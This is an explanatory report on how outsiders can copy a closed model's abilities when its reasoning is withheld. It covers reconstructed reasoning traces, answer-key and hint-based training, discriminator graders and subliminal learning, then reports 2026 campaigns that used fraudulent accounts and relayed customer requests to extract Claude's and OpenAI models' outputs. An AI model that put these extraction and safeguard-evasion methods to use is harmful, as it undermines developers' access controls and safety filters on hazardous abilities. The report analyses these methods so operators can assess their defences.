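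OpenAI has also compared traces with summaries. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents protecting exact traces as important for cyber safety. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company trained students on programming and defensive security tasks, and that students given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries, even after both had some reinforcement learning. O'Shei doesn't report the size of the difference or any result for answers alone. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its traces, but the result agrees with the experiments on R1.

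Training a student model on incomplete reasoning can be worse than training it on none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), researchers trained a model to carry out tasks on websites by imitating a stronger one. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks when it learned from the teacher's full visible reasoning, and 33.6% when it learned only from the teacher's actions. It completed 31.0% when the researchers cut off each block of reasoning after 500 characters, and 26.8% when they cut it off after 250. They think the student learned to stop mid-thought. The student completed only 24.4% when the teacher had a larger budget for thinking. The researchers suspect that this teacher reasoned more internally and wrote more condensed text for the student to learn from.

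Withholding the reasoning may matter less for students that already reason well. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 as a teacher for two kinds of task, planning trips and serving customers of an online shop. They fine-tuned three students on its successful runs, with and without the reasoning:

| Student | Trips, with reasoning | Trips, without | Customer service, with reasoning | Customer service, without |
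|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.4% | 2.4% | 15.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.1% | 20.8% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 29.8% | 16.5% | 12.8% |

The Llama student, which had failed every task before training, learned very little from the actions alone. The two Qwen students were already strong reasoning models, and for them neither kind of training data, with or without the teacher's reasoning, was consistently better. Actions reveal more than a deliverable would, since a list of searches and bookings shows how the teacher did the task. Still, if students can increasingly supply their own reasoning, an operator gains less by hiding the oracle's.

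### Reconstructed reasoning

A copier who has only questions and answers can try to fill in the missing reasoning. The study that trained students on R1's output also trained a helper model on the traces of an open reasoning model. Given a question and its answer, the helper writes reasoning that plausibly leads from one to the other, and the student then trains on the completed example. Explaining a known answer is often easier than finding it, so the helper may be able to write such reasoning for problems it couldn't have solved.

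The reconstructed reasoning does not have to match the teacher's actual reasoning. When the helper had learned from a small distilled version of R1 and saw only R1's answers, its reasoning scored 49 out of 100 for word overlap with R1's real traces. A model without this training scored 38, so much of that overlap probably comes from the subject matter.

The researchers then applied the method to GPT-5 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that reveals answers and short summaries but not its traces. They asked it 10,000 questions, which cost $70.13. The table gives the results for the Qwen student. For comparison, it includes students trained directly on the open models' traces, without any data from GPT-5 mini:

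| Training data | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning reconstructed by a helper that learned from distilled R1 | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| Distilled R1's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| Reasoning reconstructed by a helper that learned from R1 | 77.6 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
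| R1's own traces | 79.8 | 44.8 | 33.2 |

The researchers conclude that hiding the traces doesn't by itself stop others from copying a model's reasoning ability. Reconstructed reasoning was far better training data than the answers and summaries. With a helper that had learned from R1, the student scored 14 points higher on JEEBench than the original model.

However, most of that gain seems to have come from R1 itself. R1 is about as good as GPT-5 mini at mathematics, and training on R1's own traces worked slightly better than training on reconstructions of GPT-5 mini's, so a copier with R1 had little need of GPT-5 mini. The same would not be true of an oracle's imitator, because no open model would reason nearly as well as the oracle.

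The tests with distilled R1 are therefore more informative about an oracle. GPT-5 mini's answers clearly added something there, since reconstructed reasoning beat distilled R1's own traces by 10 points on MATH-500 and 12 on JEEBench. But compared with the original Qwen model, the student gained only two or three points on those tests and lost three on programming. When the researchers used R1 as the teacher and withheld the summaries too, the student scored 66.4 on MATH-500, 29.7 on JEEBench and 26.2 on LiveCodeBench, which was worse than the original Qwen model on two of the three tests.

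Asking more questions may improve these results. With the helper that had learned from R1, increasing the number of questions to GPT-5 mini from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the student's MATH-500 score from 67.0 to 80.8 and its JEEBench score from 38.8 to 47.3. The programming score fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to the helper's mathematical style of reasoning. At the same price per question, 15,000 questions would cost about $105.

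The method depends on a helper that can explain the answer. Suppose the oracle designs an antibiotic that blocks a well-known bacterial enzyme. A helper that has read the literature might recognise the enzyme's weak point and correctly explain why the molecule works. But if the drug relies on a mechanism that nobody has discovered, the helper can only make up a plausible one, and the student learns a false theory along with the drug's formula.

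The copier couldn't catch such errors by checking that the reasoning ends in the right answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after its developers trained it on reasoning traces. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of faulty reasoning steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps that the audit left unresolved. A student can get the right answers to familiar questions through faulty steps that will lead to wrong answers on new ones.

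### Using the answers as an answer key

The copier can also leave the reasoning to the student. The student attempts each question many times, and training reinforces the attempts that end in the oracle's answer. Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version for language models, called STaR, in 2022. They fine-tuned a model on the reasoning it wrote in attempts that reached the correct answer, then repeated the process. Since 2025, developers have widely used a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and the result serves as the reward.

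An answer key contains no reasoning, so hiding the oracle's traces makes no difference to this method. What matters is how often the student succeeds before training. For a student that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the pass@k formula gives these chances of at least one success in N attempts:

| Attempts (N) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.0008% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
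| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% |

On average, the first success takes 100 attempts at p = 0.01 and a million at p = 0.000001. The student that Li and colleagues trained on traces used 8,700 tokens per attempt. At that length and $2 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5 mini's output, one success would cost about $1.75 at the higher p and $17,500 at the lower. One success on each of 10,000 questions would cost about $17,500 and $175 million, respectively.

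Training stalls when p is near zero because failures alone don't tell the student which way to improve. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the student makes a group of attempts at one question, and the training program compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive Aᵢ makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its Aᵢ is about 2.6 and each of the others has an Aᵢ of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the student learns nothing from the group. At p = 0.01, about one group in 13 contains a success. Training on that group raises p, so later groups are more likely to contain successes. At p = 0.000001, the student would need about 125,000 groups to get its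 first success.

Even that success might be a lucky guess. A random guess at an AIME answer is right once in a thousand attempts, so a student that could solve a problem only once in a million attempts would guess the right answer about a thousand times for each time it solved the problem. Training would then mostly reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess.

A customer's choice of questions can weaken this protection, although it looks real for an oracle whose abilities are far above its imitators'. Suppose a problem has three steps, and the student gets each one right with probability 0.01, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts. If the customer also asks the oracle for the result of each step, the student can practise the steps separately and needs about 300 attempts to succeed once at each, even though the oracle still gives only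 results. But the customer has to know what the steps are, which may be difficult when the oracle's approach is entirely new.

An answer key works best when a question has a single short answer that's hard to guess, such as the temperature at which an alloy cracks. It is most valuable when checking the answer independently would take a long experiment. It is less useful for a task like designing a turbine blade, which has many good solutions, because the imitator's design may be good without resembling the oracle's. The oracle's answers are also less necessary for programs and formal proofs, which a computer can often check.

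### Using the answers as hints

A student that can't solve a problem by itself may still succeed if it can see the answer while it works. STaR already did this by showing the model the correct answers to questions it had failed and asking for reasoning that led to them. But the student must later solve problems without seeing the answer.

Penaloza and colleagues dealt with this by training one model in two roles. In the first role, it attempts a task with the teacher's actions in view. In the second, it attempts the same task without them. Training in the first role aims to maximise

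R − β · D(with hint ‖ without hint)

where R is the reward for completing the task, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour with the hint departs from its behaviour without it, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty favours solutions that the model might have found unaided. Both roles share the same parameters, and the second can also train directly on the first's attempts.

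The researchers drew the hints from one successful run by the teacher for each of 45 trip-planning tasks and for 300 of the 500 customer service tasks. They tested Qwen3-8B on new tasks:

| Training method | Needs the teacher's reasoning | Trips | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | No | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitation of actions, then reinforcement learning | No | 31.3% | 23.5% |
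| Imitation of reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Actions as hints (best variant for each task) | No | 44.1% | 31.1% |
| The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 45.0% | 51.3% |

The student that used actions as hints did better than one that had imitated the full reasoning, and on trip planning it almost equalled its much larger teacher. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a student can make up for missing reasoning. The comparison slightly favours the hints, because the table gives the best of three variants. The teacher also completed only about half of the tasks, so its performance wasn't far beyond what the student could learn.

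R1-Distill-Llama-8B completed none of the tasks at first and still failed when it could see the teacher's actions, so the researchers couldn't use reinforcement learning on it directly. They first had to fine-tune it on runs that included the teacher's reasoning. Training with hints then brought it to 14.1% on trip planning and 18.6% on customer service. A student this far below an oracle would need another way to get its first successes, because the oracle's operator wouldn't supply the reasoning.

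These hints also reveal more about the process than many deliverables do. A function's name and inputs show the student what to do next, whereas a drug's formula doesn't include the experiments or calculations that led to it. Penaloza and colleagues also tried giving the student only the functions' names, and in some settings this worked better than the fuller hint because it changed the student's behaviour less. Hiding some of the detail therefore doesn't always make an answer less useful for training.

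### Graders

An oracle that marks its customers' work could overcome the main weaknesses of an answer key. It could recognise a good turbine blade that looked nothing like its own. It could also give partial credit, which keeps training from stalling when every attempt fails. If the best of eight failed designs scores 30 out of 100 and the rest score 10, the student model can learn from the difference. An operator might think marking is safer than designing, because the customer receives only a number.

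Grading takes many more queries than collecting answers, however, because the student needs a new score for every attempt. A copier can reduce this cost by training a substitute grader. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, did so without asking the teacher to grade anything. They collected 200,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell them apart from the student's responses to the same prompts. The discriminator gives each response a score D, and its training minimises

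−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss is small when the teacher's response scores much higher than the student's. The student, in turn, uses the score of its own response as a reward, so it learns to write responses that the discriminator rates as highly as the teacher's. As the student improves, the discriminator keeps training too.

The student generated eight responses to each prompt in each of two passes through the data, about 3.2 million in all. Having GPT-5-Chat grade them would have taken 16 times as many queries as collecting the original responses. A strict query budget would therefore hinder someone who used the oracle as a grader far more than someone who trained a discriminator on its answers.

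*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains mathematically why this reward passes on the teacher's behaviour. With unlimited data, the best possible discriminator would give a response y to a prompt x the score

r(x, y) = log(τ(y | x) / q(y | x)) + c(x)

where τ is the probability that the teacher would write y, q is the probability of y among the responses that the discriminator learns to reject, and c depends only on the prompt. If those rejected responses come from the current student, the score is high for anything the teacher would write more often than the student does. The discriminator thus recovers from ordinary text some of the information in the probabilities that the operator withheld.

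In the experiments by Ye, Dong and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the models' responses. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after imitating GPT-5-Chat's responses and 52.1 after training with the discriminator, while GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. This is weak evidence that the student acquired GPT-5-Chat's abilities, because the student was already within two points of its teacher before training. The discriminator-trained student's responses were also about a third longer than the teacher's, which may have raised its score. Human evaluators generally preferred the discriminator-trained students to the others, but human judges had also liked the responses of the 2023 imitators, which had not become more capable.

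The method seems to work less well when the student's responses are very different from the teacher's. Ye, Dong and colleagues normally first trained the student to imitate the teacher's responses for one pass through the data. When they skipped this step for a 7-billion-parameter student, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They think this happened because the discriminator could tell the two models apart too easily for its scores to be of much use. An oracle's answers might remain easy to tell from the student's however long the student trained.

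A discriminator can also reward the wrong things. When Ye, Dong and colleagues stopped updating theirs, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were quite unlike the teacher's. Continued updating prevented this, but a discriminator still rewards only the differences it can detect. If it scores two drug formulas equally and only one of them works, it can't steer the student towards that one. The oracle could, so an operator who refuses to have it mark customers' work withholds feedback that a copier can't easily reconstruct from the oracle's answers.

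## Experiments on abilities passed through unrelated answers

An operator might try to keep a student model from learning a hazardous ability by filtering out the oracle's answers on the hazardous subject and keeping those on subjects such as bridges, crops and software. This works only if the student learns nothing about that subject from the remaining answers. Experimenters have found that a teacher's text can carry statistical traces of traits it never mentions, though these mostly affect students built from the same model as the teacher. A student built from any model can also learn a general skill from harmless answers and apply it to other subjects.

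### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the hidden traces in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded every reply that contained anything else. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

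Other groups have repeated the experiment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The students named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, up from 8% for the original model. The lists contain nothing about wolves or cats, so filtering them by subject would not remove any.

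Students often pick up something cruder than the teacher's trait. When Amjith and colleagues told the teacher to hate cats, its students picked up the topic but not the attitude, and still named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers. The attitude did pass for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

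The effect is also fragile. The wolf-loving student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers when Nief and colleagues removed a standard opening instruction that had preceded every training example. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small added set. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a preference still passed when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model.

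### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can teach anything at all. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give its core in simple algebra. Teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's training changes them by Δ_T. On an unrelated input, this shifts the teacher's output by about JΔ_T, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student then takes one gradient step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its parameters change by

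Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and the overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. It points partly along that change whenever the teacher's training affected the unrelated output. If Δ_T was a small gradient step that reduced the teacher's error on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step can't raise the student's error on that task, and usually lowers it.

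Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. A skill depends on a alone, and an unrelated output equals a + b. The teacher learns the skill by raising a to 1, which raises its unrelated output to 1. Changing either parameter could produce that output, and training the student to match it raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each. The student then matches the unrelated output and has half of the skill. In a different network, the skill might depend on a − b, and the same training would leave it unchanged.

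Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated a small experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a skill passes from a teacher model to a student through unrelated answers. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three more with no meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained the student only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits without having trained on any, compared with about 10% for guessing.

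The theorem covers only the student's first step, so Kitkana and Arora also checked the later ones. Most steps moved the student slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, although the student matched the meaningless outputs about as well as before.

However, noise images reveal an unusual amount about a network. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that noise affects all parts of a network, whereas structured inputs may use parts that have little to do with the hidden skill. Ordinary questions put to an oracle would be structured inputs. Zhang and Chen tested a closer case, using networks that classified both digits and clothing. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and trained the student only on the teacher's outputs for digits. With a very narrow network, the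 student confused the two about 41% as often as the teacher. Wider networks passed on less of the confusion, and convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none.

### Passing on a skill through text

A short instruction is enough to make a language model favour owls, so passing on that preference is weak evidence that abilities can be passed on too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore chose a task that the student couldn't already do. They gave random parameters to a tiny neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. The resulting function was arbitrary and could not have appeared in any language model's pre-training data. They trained a Qwen model on 50,000 examples of the function and used it as the teacher. It wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers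 filtered out digits and words connected with the task, then trained the student, another copy of the same Qwen model, on the rest.

They scored the student's predictions of the function by

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a correct output, ŷ is the model's answer and ȳ is the average of the correct outputs. Perfect answers score 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. The researchers compared the student with a linear formula fitted directly to examples of the function, and ran the experiment on three random functions:

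| Function | Linear formula | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The third function gave the paper's main result. A score of 0.38 means that the student's squared error was 38% lower than if it had always answered with the average, while the teacher's was 92% lower. The student's answers were off by 3.73 on average, about two fifths of the way from the 5.46 error from always giving the average to the teacher's 1.05. This is surprising for a model that had never seen an example of the function, but a skill this inaccurate would be of little practical use. With the other two functions, the student did slightly worse than the linear formula but clearly better than always giving the average.

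The student also had access to the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which an oracle's customers would lack. When the researchers trained it on the text alone, it learned only to reply with four whole numbers, and its R² was 0.00. Asking about the function directly would also be far more efficient, since the teacher reached an R² of 0.92 after training on 50,000 direct examples.

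An ability passed more easily when the student already partly had it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which the original model did correctly 27.3% of the time. They then trained a student on the text of the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, without any probabilities. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when they trained only the attention layers of both models. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. This looks more like eliciting an existing skill than teaching a new one. The result is still the most worrying of these for an operator, because the training data were ordinary answers that had passed a subject filter.

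Withholding probabilities may sometimes only increase the amount of training data a student needs to pick up a teacher's behavior. In another experiment, the teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 number lists replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts. A student trained on number lists without probabilities, from a teacher built slightly differently, needed 4.5 million lists. Its rate reached 17.0% during training but ended at 8.5%.

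### Students built from other models

An outsider's student would rarely start from the same parameters as the oracle. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counter's answers, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. But the test doesn't settle whether abilities can pass between different models, because Nemotron had almost no existing ability to strengthen. All eleven possible counts were equally common, so guessing would have scored 9.1%.

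Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for the failures. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. A student trained on the teacher's output learns a similar vector. But each model represents cats in its own way, so a vector that helps one model predict the teacher's numbers may be useless in another. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys the signal, which suggests it depends on details of the wording rather than the meaning.

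More recent results show that the barrier between models isn't absolute. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models on number lists and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
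| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance, but the typical rise between unrelated models is tiny. Many of the largest rises came after so much training that the student's general command of language had worsened. When the student could learn from the teacher's full probabilities, which an oracle's customers wouldn't see, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

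Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers, because text can hint at a subject without naming it. Tang and colleagues cite two experiments in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. In a related method, a model with a hidden instruction helps select training data from existing pairs of better and worse answers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, report that the effects of such a selection carry over to different student models. An operator who let customers rank their training data with the oracle would therefore give them a channel that a subject filter can't inspect. All these results between different models concern preferences, which are much simpler than a hazardous skill.

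### General skill from harmless answers

A student that learns to break down a problem, check its steps and notice mistakes can use those habits on subjects missing from its training data. This ordinary generalisation doesn't need a shared starting point or a hidden signal. Training a student on LIMO's mathematics solutions, which came from several sources, also raised its science score.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the same point about hazardous subjects. It reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability affects performance on nearly every task.

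Anthropic doesn't disclose which models it tested, how many exchanges it used, what the students scored before and after, or how much relevant material it counts as "little". Even a small amount could account for part of the effect. The company also doesn't say whether the exchanges included reasoning traces, which an oracle would withhold. Bare answers usually teach a student much less than traces do, so the effect may be far smaller when the student sees only answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but its claim fits what researchers have found with harmless subjects.

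The weak science scores of DeepSeek's smallest student suggest that general skill can't replace missing knowledge. Spill-over should therefore be strongest where the student has already learned the relevant facts and lacks only the ability to reason with them. Filtering the oracle's answers gives an operator no control over what students have learned from other sources.

### What a subject filter can stop

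A filter should work well at stopping the spread of particular results. If the oracle discovers a dangerous compound and never releases the formula, a student trained on its bridge designs has almost no chance of learning the formula. The random function is a small-scale version of this case, because its content didn't pass through plain text even between copies of the same model. A filter also keeps a copier from getting direct examples of the hazardous skill, which are much more efficient training data than anything else in these experiments.

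Subliminal learning should be a minor concern when outsiders build their students from other models, but the operator can't assume that they will. If the oracle was fine-tuned from an openly available model, anyone can download the same starting point. If the operator sells fine-tuning of the oracle's base model, customers can train a copy of it without seeing its parameters. Cloud and colleagues did much of their work this way, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The operator's own later models are also likely to share a base with the oracle, so training them on screened answers could still pass on the oracle's traits.

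A subject filter cannot remove general reasoning ability from answers that are useful because they are well reasoned. In some fields, harmless and hazardous work use much the same methods, so a strict filter would also block many of the answers customers need. The student wouldn't inherit the filter, so anyone who used the student would have access to whatever it had learned. Before releasing anything, an operator could train several students on the screened answers and test them on the hazardous subject to measure how much ability they gain. A good result would hold only for students like the ones tested.

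## Reported campaigns to train on other companies' models

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which answers a student had trained on and could measure how much it improved. Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from companies whose models others have tried to copy. These companies can count the requests they receive, but they usually can't observe the training that follows. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused several Chinese companies of collecting far more answers than any of the language model experiments used.

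### Anthropic's counts

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. An exchange is a request and Claude's reply. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic added larger campaigns, including one by Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models:

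| Company | Period | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not stated | 150,000 | – | February |
| Moonshot | Not stated | 3.4 million | – | February |
| MiniMax | Not stated | 13 million | – | February |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 | September |
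| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 | September |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 | September |

The campaigns in the September report total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting campaigns, so the copying may have grown by less.

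At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. At this rate, Alibaba could collect 800,000 exchanges, the number of samples DeepSeek used to train R1's students, in less than seven hours.

Not every exchange is a separate training example. A model working as an agent usually sends a new request at each step of a task, so a single task can produce dozens of exchanges. The companies also used Claude as an ordinary tool. Alibaba's staff used it to help build their training infrastructure, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. Anthropic doesn't say what share of each total became training data.

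Anthropic says it is highly confident about which companies were responsible. For the February campaigns, it compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic traced the data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it wanted to train on the strongest model available.

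The companies' requests concentrated on programming, reasoning and agentic tasks, and hundreds of accounts might send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, much as the helper models did in the earlier experiments. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude as a judge too. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning and answers into fine-tuning examples for three generations of Qwen.

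The companies therefore used Claude in most of the ways that an imitator could use an oracle, but several worked hard to obtain its reasoning, which an oracle would withhold. This fits the experiments in which student models learned less from bare answers. It also means that the campaigns don't show how well large-scale imitation would work from deliverables alone.

### Answers given to other customers

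A copier can use its customers' requests instead of writing its own questions. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. DeepSeek selected customers who used its models through certain programming tools and relayed their requests.

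The phone maker Xiaomi sent Claude conversations that people had had with Xiaomi's MiMo models, and kept the results as training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's replies to its users. Most of this traffic began as a free trial of a new MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect developers' requests.

The relayed requests included internal code from large Chinese companies and working passwords for a Russian government database. Such material is unlikely to have been invented to train a model, so the requests almost certainly came from real people. Real requests cover the tasks people want done, and an operator looking for unusual requests will find little to flag.

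Copiers can also buy answers that other people have already received. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it had bought from data vendors. The transcripts came from apps and other services that gave people access to Claude and recorded their conversations. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for this training and monitor the training runs, which may be how Anthropic found out.

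The evidence about MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax resells access to US models through a shell company, which offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. Anthropic infers that the purpose is to collect exchanges for training, but MiniMax might simply be reselling popular models to make money.

An oracle's operator could have the same problem even if every customer had an honest need for the answers. Suppose a thousand engineering firms each ask for a dozen turbine blade designs, and all submit their questions through one company's software. That company could collect 12,000 designs without the firms knowing, even though no firm had asked for a suspicious number.

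### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The activity began in early July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation.

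OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but isn't sure all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons. It describes the activity only as consistent with distillation, so its account doesn't establish that anyone trained a model on the reasoning.

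The two companies' figures allow a rough comparison of how heavily each operation used its accounts:

| Operation | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, collecting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
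| Operation reported by OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

Alibaba's average would stand out on most services, but many ordinary users send six requests a day. So in at least some of these operations, the total revealed much more than any one account's behaviour.

OpenAI and Google had already made similar complaints. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 requests. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive advantage.

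### The US government's advisory

The US government took up the accusations in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, alleged in a memo that tens of thousands of accounts were taking part in coordinated campaigns from China, according to the security association ASIS. In July, he accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

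On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. That claim is much stronger than Anthropic's request counts can support, because the counts don't show how much else went into a model.

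Some of the details are hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies list twelve US models from which they say DeepSeek distilled data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed:

| Models on the agencies' list | First available | Before R1's release | By mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
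| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
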